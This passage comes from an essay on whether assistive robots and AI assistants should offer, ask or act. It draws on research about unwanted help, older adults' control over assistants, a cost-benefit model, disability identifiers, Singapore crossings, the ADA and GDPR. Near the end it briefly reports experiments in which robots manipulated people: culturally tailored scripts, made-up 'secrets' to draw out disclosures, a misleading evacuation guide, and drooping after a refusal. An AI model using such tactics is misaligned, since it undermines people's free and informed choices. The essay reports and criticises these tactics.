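| Participant asked for it | 1.83 | 2.37 | 2.47 |
| Helper offered | 2.83 | 2.70 | 2.93 |
| Helper went ahead | Not tested | Not tested | 2.84 |

*Average threat scores from Harari and Amir. Higher scores mean people felt more threatened.*

People found offers of help more threatening than help they had asked for, and they found an offer from the PowerPoint assistant no less threatening than discovering that it had already done the work. Those who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help. Harari and Amir conclude that adding a step where users say yes or no may do little when they didn't ask for the help.

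This finding may not apply directly to robots. The assistant that offered help also told participants to upload their data, while the one that went ahead had a draft ready, so the offer meant more work. The offer also began with "let me help you with this", which isn't a very open question. The effect was small, with the way the help began explaining only about 2% of the variation in threat scores in the second experiment. Finally, people can delete unwanted slides, but a grab pulls a blind traveller off her route, even though she might feel just as belittled by an offer.

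Still, the result suggests that asking first doesn't remove the insult of being singled out. If the offer is threatening because of what it implies about a person's competence, an offer made to everyone should be less threatening. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that every employee had received the same message.

### Being able to switch it off

Older adults often want to decide whether a system should offer help at all. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes research in which many preferred assistants that wait until someone asks. Some liked features such as exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to be able to turn off the whole system and to control what it told other people, particularly healthcare providers. One participant, for example, wanted assistants to tell anyone who asked that she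 was a happy person.

*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a systematic review, found only four studies that discussed whether older adults wanted an assistant to take the initiative, so this evidence is fairly thin, and it may not apply to everyone. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), most older adults with memory impairment wanted an assistant to take an active part in decisions about their health, and to join family conversations about how its role should change. Their carers wanted to control the assistant because they felt ultimately responsible.

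An off switch alone would therefore not suit everyone. Someone whose memory is getting worse might decide, while she can still think through the options, how much the assistant should do later. María might agree now to let the assistant remind her about her tablets next year, but that wouldn't entitle her son to turn on the alerts she has refused.

### When to ask and when to act

Since at least 1999, when the computer scientist Eric Horvitz wrote about the problem, engineers have tried to balance the benefit of helping against the drawbacks of interrupting. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) applies a similar idea to a shop assistant program that compares five possible responses to a customer, including holding back.

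A simple version needs five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a person wants help, *B* the benefit of helping someone who wants it, and *C* the harm of imposing help on someone who doesn't. Let *a* be the cost of being asked, and *d* the part of the benefit that is lost while the robot asks and waits. If doing nothing scores zero, the other two options score:

- Acting unasked: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*
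- Asking first: *p*(*B* − *d*) − *a*

In the invented station, a passenger whom the less accurate age reader flagged has a 13% chance of wanting help. If *B* is 10, *C* is 6, *a* is 0.5, and waiting loses nothing, acting scores 1.3 − 5.2, or about −3.9. Asking scores 1.3 − 0.5, or 0.8, so the robot should ask.

Now suppose someone is about to fall. The chance that he wants help is 90%, the benefit is 1,000, and asking first would reduce it by 900. With *C* and *a* as before, acting scores about 899 and asking about 90, so the robot should act without asking.

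Many real cases fall between these two. AsiaOne's *'Many own a car but not a heart'* (2026) describes a video of an older woman in Singapore crossing a road with a cane in one hand and a grocery cart in the other. The light turned red before she was halfway. A passer-by took the cart and held her hand the rest of the way while vehicles, including a bus, drove past. It is unclear from the article whether he asked first. A long conversation would have been dangerous with traffic moving around her, but "Shall I take that?" takes about a second to say.

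Subtracting one formula from the other shows that acting beats asking when *pd* + *a* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit *B* cancels out, so a large benefit is no reason to act without asking unless asking would reduce it. If the last train home leaves in ten minutes, catching it may matter a great deal to a man, but there is time to ask whether he wants to.

Designers also have to estimate *B*. In *Should I Help?*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati propose that a robot should offer help only when its usefulness to the person outweighs the drawbacks of receiving it. For a task the two can share, they measure usefulness by the time saved, which depends on the skill of both the robot and the person. If a robot would need ten minutes to carry some boxes alone, its help saves five minutes for a person who would also need ten, but only 20 seconds for someone who would need two.

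Ramnauth and colleagues list four ways help can harm the recipient. It can make them look incompetent to others, lower their opinion of themselves, leave them indebted to the helper, or deprive them of practice. Ramnauth and colleagues think that looking incompetent and being indebted matter less when the helper is a robot. Their model seems sensible, but it requires information about how skilled the person is. If designers use grey hair to estimate that skill, they are still inferring vulnerability from appearance.

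### What the sum leaves out

With the figures used for the flagged passenger, and assuming no loss from waiting, the robot should do nothing if the chance that someone wants help is below 5%, ask if it is between 5% and about 92%, and act without asking if it is higher. The last rule looks wrong. In the invented care home, 95% of residents want an arm on the stairs, so the rule would allow a robot to take hold of Mrs Ellis without asking, just to avoid the inconvenience of a question.

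Raising *C* to 100 would move the limit to 99.5%, but a better answer is that Mrs Ellis has a right not to be grabbed, and a small gain in convenience can't outweigh that right. Designers could use the calculation to decide when a question is worth asking, and allow touching without permission only when a delay would be dangerous.

The average also obscures how unevenly the gains and losses are distributed. If a robot asks 100 flagged passengers, 13 of them gain 9.5 points each and 87 lose 0.5 each, for a net gain of 80 points. But the healthy 75-year-old commuter from the earlier example is asked on every journey. Over 500 journeys a year she loses 250 points, equal to the value of welcome help on 25 occasions. Her real loss is probably greater, because repeated questions also remind her that machines keep taking her for someone who can't manage. If she agreed, the robot could remember her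 refusal and stop asking.

The calculation also assumes that people who don't want help say no. The experiments about Mary suggested that some may accept to seem polite. If one in six of the people who don't want help accepts it, the expected harm is 0.87, and asking the flagged passenger becomes slightly worse than leaving them alone. Making the offer easy to refuse therefore helps more than slightly improving the age reader.

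### Offers and options for everyone

A general offer goes to everyone, so it needs no guess about who is vulnerable. But most people who receive it don't want help. The table applies the same figures to the station's 1,000 passengers, 62 of whom want help. The assumed burden on each passenger is 0.5 for a personal question, as before, and only 0.1 for an announcement.

| Method | Passengers it reaches | Of whom want help | Total score |
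|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone flagged by the less accurate age reader | 220 | 29 | 180 |
| Ask everyone struggling with a bag | 50 | 31 | 285 |
| Ask every passenger in person | 1,000 | 62 | 120 |
| Announce to everyone where to get help | 1,000 | 62 | 520 |

*Invented figures, rounded.*

Questioning every passenger does worst, which fits Kato and colleagues' view that staff shouldn't talk to everyone in sight. The announcement does best because it takes little effort and misses nobody. But it relies on people coming forward, and the puzzle experiment suggests that many hesitate. If only half of those who want help respond, the announcement's score falls to 210, below the score for asking people who are struggling. The station would also need both a sign and a voice to reach deaf and blind passengers. Combining the announcement with personal offers to people who are visibly struggling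 would probably work better than either alone.

Software can give everyone the same options even more easily. The grey-haired engineer's assistant could show all callers controls for how fast it speaks and how much detail it gives. He would leave the equations on, and a 25-year-old who finds them confusing could turn them off, so nobody would have to guess what either of them needs. Some people may never find the settings, though. Andriella and colleagues discuss letting users check the system's adjustments at key points, but note that nobody knows whether people keep responding to such requests over time.

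Another approach is to record what people say they need. In the UK, the Accessible Information Standard gives health services a way to record and flag patients' communication needs, such as large print or a sign-language interpreter, so that staff can meet them at later appointments without patients having to explain them again. But according to *Non-visible disability in the medical curriculum*, services have applied the standard inconsistently, so a patient who has stated her needs may still get a letter she can't read.

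### The Hidden Disabilities Sunflower

The Hidden Disabilities Sunflower, a green lanyard with pictures of sunflowers, lets anyone with a hidden disability show that they may need help without saying so. Some people attach a card with details. *What Is an Identifier Good for?*, an article about identifying hospital patients with dementia, reports that more than 1,800 places in the UK take part and that wearers decide for themselves when and where to put the lanyard on. The University of Hertfordshire's *What is the Hidden Disabilities Sunflower?* says the lanyard should prompt the question "How can I help you?"

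A robot could recognise the lanyard at least as easily as a white cane. People wear the lanyard to communicate something to others, whereas blind people carry a cane mainly to find kerbs. But the lanyard doesn't show what the wearer needs, so the robot would still have to ask.

The Hidden Disabilities Sunflower scheme's own *Discover the facts about the Sunflower* reports that 32% of wearers use the Sunflower when shopping and 21% when travelling abroad. These figures don't show how many people with hidden disabilities have never worn a Sunflower. A writer for Happiful found the lanyard extremely helpful when travelling, although some airport staff didn't know what it was.

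The lanyard may help people with less visible conditions avoid being challenged about them. Personnel Today reports a survey of 382 disabled people by the health company Bupa and the charity Scope, in which 71% of those with less visible conditions said someone had challenged them about their condition in the past year. But if staff get used to seeing the lanyard, they may start to doubt people who don't wear one. The woman in a reserved bus seat would then have to announce her disability to keep the seat, which is close to forced disclosure.

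Many people have good reasons to keep a disability private. Liasidou and Liasidou (2023), who examine universities' use of the Hidden Disabilities Sunflower scheme, think that discriminatory attitudes often make people reluctant to disclose hidden disabilities. An article on the scheme's website quotes someone who used to get interviews for nearly every job but struggled to get any after declaring autism on applications. In *Hidden disabilities in patients with autoimmune rheumatic disease*, some respondents worried that a badge would publicly mark them as disabled. Some people with early dementia who took part in *Is the Invisibility of Dementia a Super-Power or a Curse?* were relieved that their condition didn't show, while others felt that its invisibility led people to disbelieve or misunderstand them.

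The rheumatic disease study recommends a government-regulated identifier, ideally linked to a health ministry database, to prevent misuse. That might reassure sceptical staff, but it would exclude people who are waiting for a diagnosis and create another record of who is disabled. If wearing a lanyard leads only to a friendly question, a few false claims don't seem harmful enough to justify such a register.

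### Singapore's longer green light

Singapore's Green Man+ scheme lets people aged 60 or over and disabled people request more time to cross the road. They tap a concession card on a reader at the crossing, and the green light lasts 3 to 13 seconds longer, depending on the width of the road, according to the Land Transport Authority. The Disabled People's Association says most crossings in the scheme give about six seconds more. At some crossings, tapping a card also turns on an audible signal after 9 p.m. for people with visual impairments, according to a Land Transport Authority factsheet.

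The card shows that its holder belongs to a group, but the holder decides at each crossing whether to use it, so a 70-year-old who walks fast can leave it in her pocket. If the system is wrong about what someone needs, drivers wait a few more seconds and the pedestrian loses nothing.

Seniors used the cards about 53,200 times a month in 2015 and 69,600 times a month in 2017, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018). That is a 31% rise, but the total seems low. The ministry's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport S Iswaran to Parliamentary Question* (2021) put the number of valid concession cards of all kinds at about two million. Even if seniors held only a quarter of them, each would have used the scheme on average about once every seven months in 2017. Some probably don't need the extra time, and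 others may not know about the scheme or may live far from a crossing with a reader.

More than 1,000 crossings have readers. Kok's *More 'green man time' at half of crossings in housing estates* (2023) reported that the authority planned to add 1,500 by the end of 2027, a year later than first intended. The Ministry of Transport's *Inclusive transport infrastructure* repeats the 2027 target.

The scheme misses people without a concession card, such as a 40-year-old with a broken leg or an older tourist, since only citizens and permanent residents can apply for one. It can also give too little time. The woman in the Singapore video hadn't reached the middle when her light turned red, and the 71-second video never shows her reaching the far side, so even 13 more seconds would probably not have been enough. She also had both hands full, which makes it harder to tap a card.

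A more general solution is to give everyone more time. Singapore does this in areas called Silver Zones and Friendly Streets, where lower speed limits and road humps also slow traffic, according to a reply from the Ministry of Transport. In the same reply, the ministry reported that 27 older pedestrians died in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024 and an average of 18 a year from 2021 to 2023. These totals cover the whole country, so they can't show whether the cards or the zones work. A crossing could also use a sensor to hold traffic while anyone is still crossing. This would protect the tourist and the woman with the cart without checking anyone's age.

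### The right to turn an accommodation down

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lets people refuse any accommodation, aid, service or benefit. For example, a railway that offers blind passengers an escort can't make them use it, and can't keep them off the ordinary route because an escort is available. Federal transport rules under the Act also forbid operators from requiring disabled passengers to bring an attendant or sit in priority seats.

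The attendant rule might help the 1.30-metre passenger if her short stature counts as a disability. The taxi company would reply that it required an adult to accompany her because the software classified her as a child, so she might first have to argue about what kind of mistake this was.

The right to refuse has limits. An employee can turn down a screen reader, but if she can't do the essential parts of her job without it, the law may no longer treat her as qualified. The Act also protects disabled people, not older people as such, so the engineer couldn't rely on it merely because software thought he looked old. He also can't refuse an adjustment he doesn't know about.

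### Data protection and inferred disability

European Union law limits what a company may do with a guess about someone's health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data, including information about disabilities, as a special category. Organisations may process it only under listed exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or the need to protect someone's life when they can't consent.

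EU law's special protection for health data covers inferences as well as medical records. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule requiring the names of officials' partners to be published, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The court held that data revealing sensitive information indirectly also belongs to the specially protected categories. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A robot that records a sighted man with a folded umbrella as blind would therefore seem to have processed health data about him.

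Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, footage of somebody in a wheelchair belongs to a special category of personal data if an organisation analyses it to deduce something about the person's health. Filming alone doesn't automatically put the footage in that category. A company that uses a mobility-aid detector to decide who needs help is more or less doing this kind of analysis. A camera that detects people so that a robot can avoid them carries much less legal risk.

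This is a problem for robots designed to ask first, because software that looks for canes has to analyse the image before anyone can agree to it. Deleting the image at once lowers the risk, but the law probably still applies to the company because it covers brief processing too. Designers can avoid most of the problem by having the robot respond to closed stairs and repeated wrong turns instead of canes.

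Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. A company might argue that someone wearing a Sunflower lanyard has done this. The argument would be much weaker for a white cane, and even a lanyard wearer may want staff to notice without wanting a company to keep a record. Age is not a special category, so a note that a passenger looked over 70 gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

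### Whether consent to a robot is informed

Consent is worth less if people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that people can give informed consent to social robots, which use smiles, eye contact and hesitation to get human responses. A robot that keeps facing someone seems to be paying attention, but its software may only be tracking a face. It can also close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording.

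Robots have influenced people's behavior in experiments. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script matched to their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. In an evacuation exercise, people followed a robot that took a wrong turn.

Berzuk and colleagues separate two problems. People may not know what a robot can do, which an explanation could fix. They may also react to its smile even when they know there is no feeling behind it, much as people grow attached to characters in a film, and more information wouldn't change that.

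Human helpers smile too, and people can still consent to their help. How much someone needs to know depends on what they are agreeing to. To let a robot carry her bag up the stairs, a passenger needs to know where it is going and how to stop it. If she had to sit through an explanation of its cameras first, being asked would soon be more trouble than the help was worth. Before the robot remembers her or sends information to her son, she needs to know much more, and she should be able to decide later, when she isn't standing on a platform with a train coming in.

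Designers have a reason to keep a robot's offers of help plain. A robot that asks permission but droops its head when someone says no makes the refusal feel unkind. People who already accept unwanted help to avoid seeming rude would be especially easy to pressure this way. The robot could simply say "All right" and roll away.
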